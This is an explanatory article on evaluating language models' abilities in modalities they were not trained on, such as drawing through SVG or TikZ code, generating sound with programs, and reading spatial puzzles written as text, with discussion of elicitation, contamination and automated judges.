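# Measuring capabilities in modalities a model was never trained on

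## What it means for a modality to be untrained

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound, movement or molecular structure. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text, and many earlier ones learned only from text. Some of these text-only models nevertheless have abilities in other modalities. For instance, they can write programs that draw recognisable pictures, although their training data contained no pictures.

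Evaluators, the people who test AI systems, study abilities in untrained modalities partly out of scientific interest, because these abilities are evidence about how much of the world a model can learn from text. They also study them for safety. Before a developer releases a model, evaluators often have to judge whether it could help someone do serious harm, and some of the worrying tasks involve molecules or laboratory equipment rather than prose. Whether evaluators can justify skipping a test because nobody trained the model on that modality depends on what "trained on" means.

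### How a model learns, and what counts as text

Before training, software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a bracket, a digit. The model then works through the text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce the average of

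−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 Flash model on 32 trillion tokens, according to Deutscher (2026), in *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8*. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, then turns the result into something that follows instructions.

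The training rule applies in the same way to a novel, a spreadsheet and the source code of a video game, regardless of what they mean. To predict such strings well, a model has to learn whatever regularities they contain. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every string on the internet as "text", including code.

Many of those strings are encodings. An encoding is a way of writing data of one modality in another. A picture can become a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. In ABC notation, a system for typing tunes, "Frère Jacques" begins `C D E C`. Chemists write ethanol as `CCO` in SMILES, a notation that sets out a molecule's atoms and bonds in a line and leaves most hydrogen atoms implicit. For drawings, web browsers read a format called Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), in which a red circle above a blue rectangle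 looks like this:

```
<svg width="100" height="100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="25" r="15" fill="red"/>
  <rect x="25" y="50" width="50" height="30" fill="blue"/>
</svg>
```

Drawing this correctly requires more than knowing the names of the shapes. In SVG the vertical coordinate increases downwards, so "above" means a smaller number. The code positions a circle by its centre and a rectangle by its top left corner. The circle's lowest point is therefore at 25 + 15 = 40, ten units above the rectangle's top edge at 50. The shapes are aligned horizontally because the middle of the rectangle, at 25 + 50/2 = 50, matches the circle's centre. For a ball resting on a box, `cy` would have to be 35.

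A model could learn all of this without seeing an image. It could also reproduce one of the many similar fragments in its training data, and the output would look the same. For this reason, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, kept SVG out of their main tests of spatial layout and designed a small drawing language with six commands for the models to use instead. Language models see SVG in general web data, and some developers also fine-tune them specifically to write it, a line of work that *DuetSVG* (2025) describes, so a model with no training on images can still have a good deal of training on drawings.

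A model that draws by writing code is using an indirect channel, which means it handles one modality through another. The information such a channel carries depends on what the text contains. The table lists the main kinds of material.

| What text supplies | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | "Strawberries are red and carry their seeds on the outside" | Exact shape and texture |
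| Commented graphics code | An SVG circle with the label "sun" | The look of a real scene |
| Coordinates | The latitude and longitude of a city; the positions of atoms in a crystal | Whatever lies between the listed points |
| Musical notation | `C D E C` | The sound of the instrument and the player's timing |
| Phonetic spelling | /naɪt/ for both "night" and "knight" | The speaker's voice |
| Sequence databases | A protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid | The shape into which the chain folds |

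Commented code is unusually useful training data because it puts words next to the geometry they stand for, but this also makes it poor test material. To test whether models could recognise a drawing from its code, Sharma and colleagues avoided code from the internet, because its comments and variable names would give the answer away. Instead, they asked people to make new drawings and recorded each drawing's steps as code.

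### Three meanings of "never trained on"

When a developer says it never trained a model on images, it may mean that the training data contained no photographs, video frames or other pixel data. A text-only model is untrained on images in this strict sense, the sense that matters when asking what a model can learn from text alone.

The developer may instead mean that training included images but nothing that paired them with words, such as captions. For example, a model trained on millions of protein sequences, but on no descriptions of what those proteins do, might continue a sequence plausibly and still be unable to answer a question about it in English. Text-only models have never received a picture, but the commented graphics code in their training data pairs words with encoded pictures.

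The statement may also concern only output, meaning that the model has no built-in way to produce an image, even if it accepts images as input. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, the model accepted both images and text but produced only text (Kahn, 2023).

A modality can be untrained in one of these senses and not in another, so evidence about one sense does not carry over to the others. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?*, Zhou, Ban and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra draw by setting pixels, placing shapes, writing SVG or other graphics code, and operating a paint program. The results varied by interface. In some set-ups the model looked at its unfinished picture and corrected it. The model can evidently take images as input, so its drawings are evidence of how well a model can produce images indirectly, but they show little about what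 a model learns about appearance from text.

### The GPT-4 unicorn

The question became widely known through a drawing of a unicorn in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw the unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures in the typesetting system LaTeX. The model's code produced a recognisable animal.

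A unicorn is harder to draw than a circle above a rectangle because the program has to place a body, legs, a head and a horn in roughly the right proportions, and ordinary descriptions of unicorns do not include coordinates. The model may have learned from text how the parts of an animal fit together and turned that knowledge into geometry. It may instead have recalled and adapted TikZ drawings of horses or unicorns from its training data. Its training may also have included images, in which case the drawing would not be evidence of what the model learned from text.

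Only the training data could distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI did not release it. The third became harder to dismiss when OpenAI publicly launched GPT-4 as a model that accepts images. Sharma and colleagues deliberately tested the text version of GPT-4, not the one with vision, but that does not establish what data the underlying model was trained on.

They also tried to get round the problem by requesting the same pictures in four programming languages, reasoning that a concept that survives the change of language is less likely to be memorised code. This makes simple recall a weaker explanation, but it cannot rule out training on images. MIT CSAIL's *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, an article from the laboratory where the team worked, attributes the models' visual knowledge to descriptions of shapes and colours across the internet, in language and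 in code. It also acknowledges that the origin of that knowledge was hard to investigate because the researchers had no access to the training sets. The attribution is plausible but remains a hypothesis for these models.

### Which cases are still clean in late 2026

Most leading models now train on images, and a family of models can make this change quickly. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still listed multimodal abilities as work in progress. In August the company launched a version of V4 Flash that analyses images. By September it had a successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that trained on image data from the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict tokens.

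Text-only models with open weights (parameters published for anyone to run) are the obvious place to look for clean cases. Nedungadi and colleagues tested eight of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. All eight are small, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, compared with 552 billion in the main part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A small model's failure at a task is weak evidence about what a text-only model of the largest size could do, and hardly anyone still builds those.

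Open weights do not imply open data, either. *OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), criticizes developers for often withholding the pre-training data even of models they call open. This still happens. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers published their own data and code but started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data is not fully available. For most models, then, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the model is "text-only".

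Ai2 released the training data for Olmo 3, its model from November 2025, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) itemises the 5.93 trillion tokens of the main training mix. About three quarters came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub. Less than 1% was LaTeX source from scientific papers, but that is still some 51 billion tokens. TikZ figures are written inside LaTeX documents, so some of those tokens may well be drawings in TikZ, the language GPT-4 used to draw its unicorn. A sceptic can search the Olmo 3 data for such drawings, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4.

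Even this case is complicated, because Ai2 extracted text from the PDFs with *olmOCR* (2025), a tool that relies on a vision-language model, which is trained on images as well as text. Olmo 3 received only the transcribed text from those pages, not the pixels. On the other hand, Ai2 discarded PDFs in which numbers made up more than 20% of the content, and web pages with too many symbols. These rules probably removed many lists of coordinates and other encodings, so a corpus of "all text" may contain less about space and shape than one would guess.

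For the strongest models, the remaining clear cases of untrained modalities are mainly outputs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes in images and text but generates only text, so it has to write any picture as code or in some other encoding.

Training data for some other modalities is scarce everywhere. Phones do not record smells, and the web has no archive of odour measurements on the scale of its photographs, so a language model can learn about smell only from descriptions and molecular formulas. Movement is a less clear case, because video contains plenty of evidence about how bodies move but does not record the forces at a joint or the commands a motor receives. Robotics companies do collect such data, for purpose-built models.

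### Whether an ability exists, and how large it could be

In any of these cases, an evaluator needs to find out whether the model has the ability and how large the ability could be. A single test of default behaviour can't settle either question, because the model may have a latent capability, meaning one it does not show by default but could show with some feasible prompt, tool or training. Sharma and colleagues note that a model that fails to draw a concept may still have relevant knowledge that the prompt did not bring out, and they found that repeatedly asking a model to improve its own drawing code led to better pictures. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, feedback or training.

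The question of size is harder because the full ability depends on every feasible way of eliciting it. Let E be the set of these methods, and let s(e) be the model's score under method e. The full ability is the maximum of s(e) over E. An evaluator tries only a handful of methods, so the best recorded score, measurement error aside, is at most that maximum. To show that the ability reaches some level t, the evaluator needs only one method with s(e) ≥ t, after ruling out luck and contamination (the presence of test items or close copies in the training data). To show that the ability stays below t, the evaluator needs s(e) < t for every method in E, including those that nobody has tried or thought of.

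An untrained modality makes this worse, because a low score has more possible causes. Nedungadi and colleagues point out that when a model draws badly, it may have failed to compose the scene, it may have composed the scene but been unable to express it in the programming language, or the medium may have been too restrictive. Only the first is a limit on spatial ability. An evaluator who tried only one encoding could not tell these causes apart, and might report a limit of TikZ as a limit of the model.

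E also changes after the test. If an evaluator had measured in April 2026 how well V4 Flash could interpret pictures pasted in as grids of numbers, the score might have been accurate for that set-up. But four months later DeepSeek was selling a version that reads images directly and, as Deutscher noted, had disclosed nothing about its architecture. Anyone with the published weights of V4 Flash and enough hardware could have attempted something similar. An upper limit on an ability therefore holds only for a stated range of tools, effort and further training, and anyone arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous must specify and defend that range.

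## Pictures and sounds produced by writing code

In a production test, a model has to make something in a modality it was never trained on. The evaluator names a thing, the model writes a program to produce it as a picture or sound, and a person or another model judges the result. Few published tests rule out both that the model recalled an existing program and that it was trained on images or recordings.

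### Drawing, recognising and correcting

The GPT-4 unicorn was a single picture, whereas Sharma and colleagues built the first systematic test of drawing with code, using three sets of prompts of increasing difficulty. The first set combined simple shapes, from points and lines to solids, with 32 attributes such as colour, texture and location. This gave more than 400,000 descriptions, of which the researchers sampled 1,500. The second set contained 1,000 common objects, and the third contained 1,000 photograph captions describing whole scenes. Two versions of GPT-3.5 and the text version of GPT-4 had to draw these using TikZ, Processing and the Python libraries matplotlib and turtle.

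The main analysis leaves out Llama 2 70B, GPT-J and GPT-2 because they could not reliably write drawing code that ran. These were the only models tested that had published weights, so the main results rest entirely on models that outsiders cannot inspect.

The team scored the drawings with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compared each drawing with every description in the same set, and the score was the percentile rank of the correct description. A drawing whose own description ranked first scored 100%, and a meaningless drawing would score 50% on average. Median scores were highest for shapes, lower for objects and lowest for scenes. Some scenes still came out well, including a birthday cake in the shape of a car and a deliberately blurred view of scooters on a wooded road. The models did badly at textures, exact outlines,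 points of contact between objects and, oddly, digits. They drew complicated scenes more accurately in Processing and TikZ than in the two Python libraries, so part of the measured limit came from the drawing language used.

Recognition was much weaker. The researchers tested it with the new human drawings, recorded as code, keeping only the 162 objects and 113 scenes that CLIP could match to their prompts well enough. The model read the code and chose one of five descriptions, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-4 scored 23.4% on objects and 21.2% on scenes, while GPT-3.5 scored 22.8% and 38.0%. With so few drawings, a guessing model's score would typically vary by three or four percentage points, so only GPT-3.5's score on scenes is clearly above chance. It is hard to see why GPT-4 would lack an ability that GPT-3.5 had.

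Sharma and colleagues conclude that a model can fail to recognise a concept that it draws well, and observe that the drawings it fails to recognise tend to be unusual depictions. The form of the code may matter too. A programmer who draws a house writes a few shapes in a sensible order, whereas a recording of someone sketching for two minutes is a long list of strokes at arbitrary coordinates. Either way, an evaluator can't treat a model's ability to recognise drawings as an upper limit on its ability to make them.

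The third experiment tested whether models could correct their own drawings. The researchers gave a model its own code, told it that the code did not accurately represent the concept, and asked how it could do better. The model never saw the picture. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. Because extra attempts alone could raise a score, the researchers also took the best of 20 independent drawings of each concept, and correction produced better results. An evaluator who recorded only GPT-3.5's first attempts would have underestimated its drawing ability by roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

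### A vision system trained on the drawings

The same team then used the drawings as training data. If the drawings contain real information about how things look, a network that learns from them should get better at recognising photographs. The researchers blended 80,000 drawings at random to make 1.3 million images, and used these to train a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, without labels. They then froze the network and trained one final layer to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories.

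| Images that trained the network | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Models' drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| All the models' drawings | 36.2% |
| Textures from human-written graphics programs | 44.8% |
| Those textures plus all the drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.6% |

Training on fractals, which depict no objects, still gives 23.9% accuracy, so a large part of the gain comes from training on varied images of any kind. The 12-point gap between fractals and the models' drawings is a fairer estimate of what the drawings contribute, although the two collections differ in more than subject matter. Adding the drawings to the human-written textures raised accuracy by only 1.2 points.

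GPT-4 is the model in this study most likely to be suspected of having been trained on images. In the row without its drawings, accuracy drops by less than three points, so the result does not depend on GPT-4. The final layer learned its categories from labelled photographs, so that step still depends on them.

### Coding agents in 2026

By October 2026, the standard of drawing by code had changed a great deal. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentDrawBench, from 200 prompts in four published benchmarks. The prompts range from photographic scenes and people to posters and diagrams. They gave them to coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over several turns. A harness is the software that gives such a model tools, feedback and a format for its answers. In the main harness, the agent painted on a persistent canvas with JavaScript commands (Canvas 2D) and could inspect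 the result after each turn. Other harnesses offered tools ranging from basic shapes to Blender, which renders three-dimensional scenes.

The researchers measured structural fidelity and overall preference. For structural fidelity, a vision-language model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it showed the right number of objects or the requested words, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. For overall preference, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the agent's picture with one from OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Canvas 2D, along with checklist scores for gpt-image-1 and its successor.

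| Kind of picture | Astra, checklist | gpt-image-1, checklist | gpt-image-2, checklist | Astra preferred to gpt-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 13.0% |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 6.0% |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% | 24.4% |
| Stylised illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 92.4% | 35.2% |
| Design and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
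| All 200 prompts | 85.8% | 68.8% | 90.7% | 47.7% |

When drawing people, Astra met the checklist about as often as gpt-image-1 did, yet the judge preferred Astra's pictures only 6% of the time. A separate comparison of ten visual qualities helps explain this. Astra won 77.6% of the comparisons on typography but 15.4% on anatomy and 13.1% on materials. Code works well for counts, positions and lettering but poorly for skin and light. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tested language models for years, reaches a similar conclusion from practical use in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026). He prefers code for diagrams, posters and game assets but still sees a place for dedicated image models in photorealistic work.

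The other two agents the team tested can handle images, as Astra can, so none of these results are evidence about text-only models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 64.6% on the checklist with the same harness. The newsletter Latent Space reported that Moonshot announced the model with native multimodal input, and Willison (2026) found in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that it described a picture accurately. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which trained on images, scored 74.7%. These scores show what a capable model can express through code, so they are a useful reference point for testing text-only models the same way.

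The harness had a large effect on the results. Astra's checklist score fell from 85.8% with Canvas 2D to 71.5% when it could place only basic shapes. In an early version of the shapes harness, the instructions didn't state that the software would execute drawing commands in the order listed. The model placed only one shape per turn, and 3 of 9 pilot runs reached the turn limit with unfinished pictures, which would have looked like an inability to draw. After one sentence was added to state the order of execution, the model placed 20 to 64 shapes per turn and no run reached the limit.

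Increasing the revision budget within one harness achieved less. When Zhou and colleagues quadrupled it, the checklist score rose from 85.6% to 86.8%, and the judge preferred the longer runs only 50.5% of the time. Evaluators who only increased the budget in the shapes harness might have placed the limit of Astra's ability well below what it could do with Canvas 2D.

### Drawing without looking

An agent that sees its canvas can correct mistakes by eye, so the researchers also tested Astra with the canvas hidden. It still received the results of running its code, such as error messages. Its checklist score was 83.0%, compared with 85.6% when it could see the canvas. Astra evidently plans most of a composition in coordinates before seeing any of it. But the checklist mostly covers content, so it would miss much of any improvement in appearance that came from looking.

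The team also tested Astra without a drawing program. They asked it to imagine a picture on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels and give the colour of one pixel, in each of 16,384 sessions that had no access to one another's answers. The assembled answers for the Mona Lisa showed a light oval face with dark hair around it, a dark torso and a lighter patch near the hands, but the facial features were not visible. Repeated questions about the same pixel produced exactly the same colour only 2% to 38% of the time, depending on the subject, but the answers differed by only about 10 steps on a scale of 255.

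Zhou and colleagues interpret this as support for shared internal imagery, a representation of the scene that exists before the model chooses how to draw it. A more modest explanation also fits, since every session used the same parameters. If those parameters encode that a sunset has a bright band near the horizon, independent answers will agree without any session forming a whole picture. The method is valuable under either explanation because the model can't complete the task by recalling a drawing program. It also doesn't require access to the weights. A text-only model would be a more informative subject than Astra.

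Drawings of the same prompt through different harnesses also resembled one another. The researchers shrank each picture to a 16-by-16 grid of grey squares and correlated the brightness values. Pictures of the same prompt from different two-dimensional code harnesses had an average correlation of 0.60, close to the 0.66 between two independent SVG drawings. The correlation between pictures of different prompts was 0.01. This makes it less likely that the model was recalling a separate stock drawing for each language, though the similarity could still reflect common habits of composition for a given subject.

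In another experiment, Astra received a list of furniture, chose how to arrange it in a room, and drew the view in one direction after another. The researchers deleted each drawing from the conversation once it was finished. Even so, 99% of the pieces were on the same wall in the drawings as in the model's final floor plan, compared with 31% expected by chance. When the model drew each view in a fresh session, agreement was only 24%. But the model kept its hidden reasoning between turns and might have written the arrangement down there, so the experiment can't show whether it relied on a mental picture or on written notes.

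### Answering questions from a drawing's code

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether Astra could go from code back to content. Astra looked at 200 pictures from WorldBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and redrew each as SVG before receiving the question. In fresh sessions, it then answered from the original picture, the SVG code, or the picture that the code produced. It got 74.0% right from the originals, 69.0% from the code and 65.0% from the redrawn pictures. In one case where the correct answer was four buttons, it counted three from the photograph and four from its own code.

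Code's advantage over the redrawn picture could be due to chance. Of the 200 questions, 19 were answered correctly from the code but not from the redrawn picture, and 11 the other way round. If the two formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Code also beat the original pictures in two of the seven subject areas, but those had only 23 and 25 questions.

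A larger gap in the design is that the researchers did not report a blind baseline, which is the score a model gets from the question and answer options alone. Guessing among four options gives 25%, but a well-informed model can often do better by rejecting implausible answers. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 69% came from the code.

The difference between this 69% and GPT-4's near-chance recognition score in the study by Sharma and colleagues also can't be credited entirely to progress in reading code. Astra read programs that it had written itself while looking at the picture, and such programs can contain words copied from the image or other readable clues. The human drawings given to GPT-4 contained only strokes, shapes, positions and colours. A fairer test of reading would give a current model the same recorded human drawings.

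### The pelican on a bicycle

Drawing tests are especially prone to contamination because a good prompt soon becomes popular. Since October 2024, Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and published the results. For about a year, the quality of the pelican tracked the general quality of the model surprisingly well. By July 2026, Willison wrote, that connection had been "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, drew better pelicans than Claude Fable 5, which Willison considered the stronger model overall.

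One possible reason is that developers train on the prompt. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a developer who did so would get caught, because anyone could ask for other animals on other vehicles and see that the drawings were worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, denied that the company optimised for SVG art. Suspicion persisted partly because the pictures looked so alike. OtherShrezzing, a Hacker News commenter, objected that models draw the pelican in a fairly uniform style although the prompt specifies none, and Willison acknowledged a bias towards red bicycles travelling from left to right. These similarities could come from training on published pelicans or from the way people usually draw bicycles.

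Comparisons between models also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) tried all five levels. The lowest used 1,998 tokens and cost 10 cents, while the highest used 65,927 tokens, cost $3.30 and produced the best pelican Willison had seen from an Anthropic model. Effort does not explain every difference between models, however. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra at its lowest level drew a better pelican than GPT-5.6 Sol at any level. Each judgement rests on one drawing per setting and one person's taste.

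In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) systematically ran the check on other animals and vehicles. Seven models drew every combination of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) and six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Each model drew each of the 48 combinations three times, for 1,008 drawings in total. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and each drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

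The famous combination did poorly. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. But a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, so low raw scores cannot rule out special training. Castillo therefore fitted a statistical model of the form

score = model + combination + (model × pelican) + (model × bicycle) + (model × pelican on bicycle) + noise

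The first term measures how well a model draws in general, and the second measures how hard each combination is for all the models. The remaining terms measure a model's extra advantage on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together, compared with the average of the seven models. If one developer had trained on the prompt, its model should have a clear advantage in at least one of these remaining terms.

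Castillo found little sign of this. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, all within chance. For bicycles, only Gemini 3.5 Flash had a statistically significant advantage, of 0.27 points, and about one such result would be expected by chance among the 21 effects tested. The largest effect for the exact combination was GLM-5.2's +0.35 (p = 0.12), which implies a standard error of about 0.22 points. At that level of error, the test would miss a real boost of 0.45 points in one model about half the time. The grid therefore rules out heavy training on the prompt by a single developer but could miss lighter training.

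It could also miss training that the developers had in common. If all seven had trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, the second term would include the boost, making the combination look easier than it is. The combination's rank of 42nd is evidence against a large shared boost, although nobody knows where it would have ranked without one.

Training on SVG drawing in general is even harder to detect. Suppose a developer adds a million SVG drawings of every kind to the training data, and the model's scores rise by one point across the grid. A pelican on a bicycle goes from 2.5 to 3.5, and a cat in a boat from 3.5 to 4.5. The gap between them stays the same, so the effects for pelicans and bicycles remain at zero, and the increase appears only in the first term, as general drawing ability. The same would happen if a developer had trained the model to draw many animals and many vehicles,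 which Willison thinks is possible in Gemini's case.

One way to detect such training is to request the same scenes in SVG and in a language that developers have less reason to train models on, such as turtle or the small invented language that Nedungadi and colleagues used. SVG may be easier to write for other reasons, so a gap between the languages in a single release proves little. A gap that widens from one release to the next because SVG drawings improve and the others do not would be better evidence of targeted training. Martin Breuss provides some informal material for this comparison in *GPT-6 Astra Draws a Python Reading a Book*, where Astra draws with turtle, but a single picture without an SVG counterpart cannot show a gap.

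Whether general SVG training counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should record its drawing ability, even if that ability came from a lot of practice. But practice on SVG makes the result a poor guide to how the model would handle an encoding it had never practised. Even for a model that comes close to text-only, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in Castillo's grid, a good drawing would not show how much SVG practice the model had received.

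### Notes, noises and speech

The same approach works for sound, because a short program can generate a recording. In *Probing Audio-Generation Capabilities of Text-Based Language Models*, Anbazhagan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to write Python programs that produce musical notes, environmental sounds and spoken words. Llama 3.1 is a text-only model, which makes this a cleaner test than most of the drawing studies.

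Notes are the easiest because text contains the relevant formulas. Digital instruments number their pitches, and pitch number p has the frequency

f = 440 × 2^((p − 69)/12) hertz

so pitch 60, middle C, is about 262 hertz. A simple program can then build a plucked or struck note by adding up waves and letting them fade:

s(t) = e^(−dt) × [a₁ sin(2πft) + a₂ sin(4πft) + a₃ sin(6πft) + …]

Here t is time, d sets how fast the note dies away, and a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the strengths of the fundamental and its overtones, which help distinguish one instrument from another. The prompts gave the pitch, loudness, instrument and a description of the note's quality, and the models had to supply the rest.

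Out of 1,500 notes, Llama produced 1,163 working audio files and GPT-4 produced 919. Many programs crashed because they called Python modules that did not exist or were out of date, which is a failure of programming and says little about sound. The team compared the working files with real notes by means of the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). To calculate it, a neural network converts each recording into lists of numbers that describe its sound. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of these lists for the generated audio, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those for the real audio, the distance is

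FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance is zero when the two sets of statistics match. It has no natural scale, so the researchers asked people to listen to samples at several distances. They used the answers to class notes below 10 as highly similar to the real ones, those from 10 to 15 as moderately similar, and those above 15 as clearly different. Scores ranged from 1.44 for a mallet instrument to about 200 for a bass. For six of the ten instruments, the median note was moderately similar, which typically means it has the right pitch but lacks the character of the instrument. GPT-4's working notes were almost always better than Llama's.

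Two models each tried to synthesise 200 kinds of environmental sound, such as a bell or a knock on a door, under two different prompts. Of the 800 attempts, 533 produced a file. Each file was then tested with CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that rates how well a sound matches a text. CLAP picked the intended sound from five options for 119 files, or about 22%. Guessing would give 20%, or about 107 files, and chance variation of nine files either way would be ordinary. The score is therefore no evidence that the sounds were recognisable, although Anbazhagan and colleagues take it as a sign of basic acoustic knowledge. The sounds may still have been recognisable, because the researchers heard characteristic features in some of the files that CLAP misclassified, and they did not report how often CLAP would identify real recordings in the same test.

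GPT-4, Llama and GPT-4o all failed to produce speech. The researchers asked for one of 35 short words, supplied a phonetic description, and counted no successes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had been trained on audio that included speech and still could not build a word from waves in code, so the text-only models' failure does not show that they lacked knowledge of how speech sounds. The results for musical notes are also ambiguous. GPT-4o did better on seven of the ten instruments, but only slightly, which could mean that text teaches a model nearly as much as recordings do, or that writing code from scratch held all the models back.

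*The Goldborg Variations*, a newer, informal art project with models from 2025 and 2026, gave language models eight bass notes from Bach in Strudel, a programming language for live electronic music, and had them repeatedly develop the piece. Strudel supplies instruments, effects and speech, so the models had to organise the music but didn't have to synthesise its sounds from scratch. GPT-5.2 used spoken samples in all 15 of its pieces. This shows that an ability that looks absent in one harness can take a single function call in another, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 could synthesise a voice. After listening to many of the pieces, the project's creator could tell the work of Claude Opus 4.5 from that of Opus 4.6 in 13 of 14 blind trials, which is good evidence that the models have consistent styles but weak evidence of musical skill.

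Developers of audio software have since trained models specifically for such tasks. *One Prompt, Many Sounds* (2026) describes language models that learn from listeners' choices how to set an equaliser from a verbal instruction. In *AutoSynth*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two million pairs of sounds and synthesiser programs to write the settings for a given sound. Results from these systems cannot show what a text-only model has already learned, but they indicate how much fine-tuning could add.

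### Automated judges

All these studies rely to some extent on a model to judge the output, because it would be hard to have people rate every picture and sound. The models' judgements agree with people's to a degree. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between CLIP's ranking of the drawings and people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues showed each pair of pictures to Gemini in both orders and counted a win only if the same picture won twice, because model judges can favour whichever picture comes first. They acknowledge that people checked few of the judgements.

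A judge can also belong to the same model family as a model it rates. In Castillo's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna rated drawings by GPT-5.6 Terra. If Luna raised all of Terra's scores by the same amount, the term for general drawing ability would absorb the increase and the contamination test would still be valid, but a ranking of the seven models would unfairly favor Terra. Ambiguous prompts can also make a judge's scores misleading. Models often read "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on one, and in 25 of 168 such drawings a second model found no vehicle. The low scores for planes therefore reflect the ambiguity of the word as well as drawing skill.

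The problem becomes worse when a system optimises for its judge. Wu and colleagues compared AutoSynth with CTAG, an older method that searches for synthesiser settings that score well on CLAP. Across 128 descriptions of sounds, CTAG's sounds were closer to the text by average CLAP distance (0.519 against 0.550). But ten professionals who knew synthesisers judged AutoSynth's sounds the better match. An evaluator who lets a model revise its work until an automated judge approves runs the same risk, and needs a different judge, or people, for the final score.

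Evaluators can check how reliable a judge is by giving it material of known quality. Sharma and colleagues partly did this by running CLIP on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a dedicated image generator, which gave them a high reference score to compare with the 50% expected by chance. Real recordings and random noise would have provided similar reference points for the CLAP test of environmental sounds. If CLAP had recognised 90% of the real recordings, a score of 22% would have been convincing evidence that the programs had failed. The test could hardly have detected success if CLAP had recognised only 30% of them.

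## Spatial puzzles and raw signals given as text

In a reading test, the evaluator writes a picture, a game board or a recording as text and asks the model a question about it. Most such questions have one right answer, so nobody has to judge how good a drawing looks. But a model may answer wrongly because of how the evaluator wrote the data, or answer correctly without using the data.

### One puzzle in three encodings

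Take a board with three rows and four columns, on which 0 stands for black and 2 for red. The rule is that a red cell grows a line down to the bottom edge:

```
0 2 0 0         0 2 0 0
0 0 0 0    →    0 2 0 0
0 0 0 0         0 2 0 0
```

A person sees the line drop. A language model gets a string of characters, which depends on how the evaluator reads out the cells.

| Encoding | Before | After |
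|---|---|---|
| Row by row | `0200/0000/0000` | `0200/0200/0200` |
| Column by column | `000/200/000/000` | `000/222/000/000` |
| Positions of red cells (row, column) | `(1,2)` | `(1,2) (2,2) (3,2)` |

If the board is written row by row, the model has to work out that "below" means "five characters later", whereas column by column it only has to repeat the 2 until it reaches a slash. The list of positions makes the line easy to extend, but it would make a hole in a ring harder to notice. Row-by-row text also gets harder as boards grow, because on a board 64 cells wide, a cell and the one beneath it are 65 characters apart.

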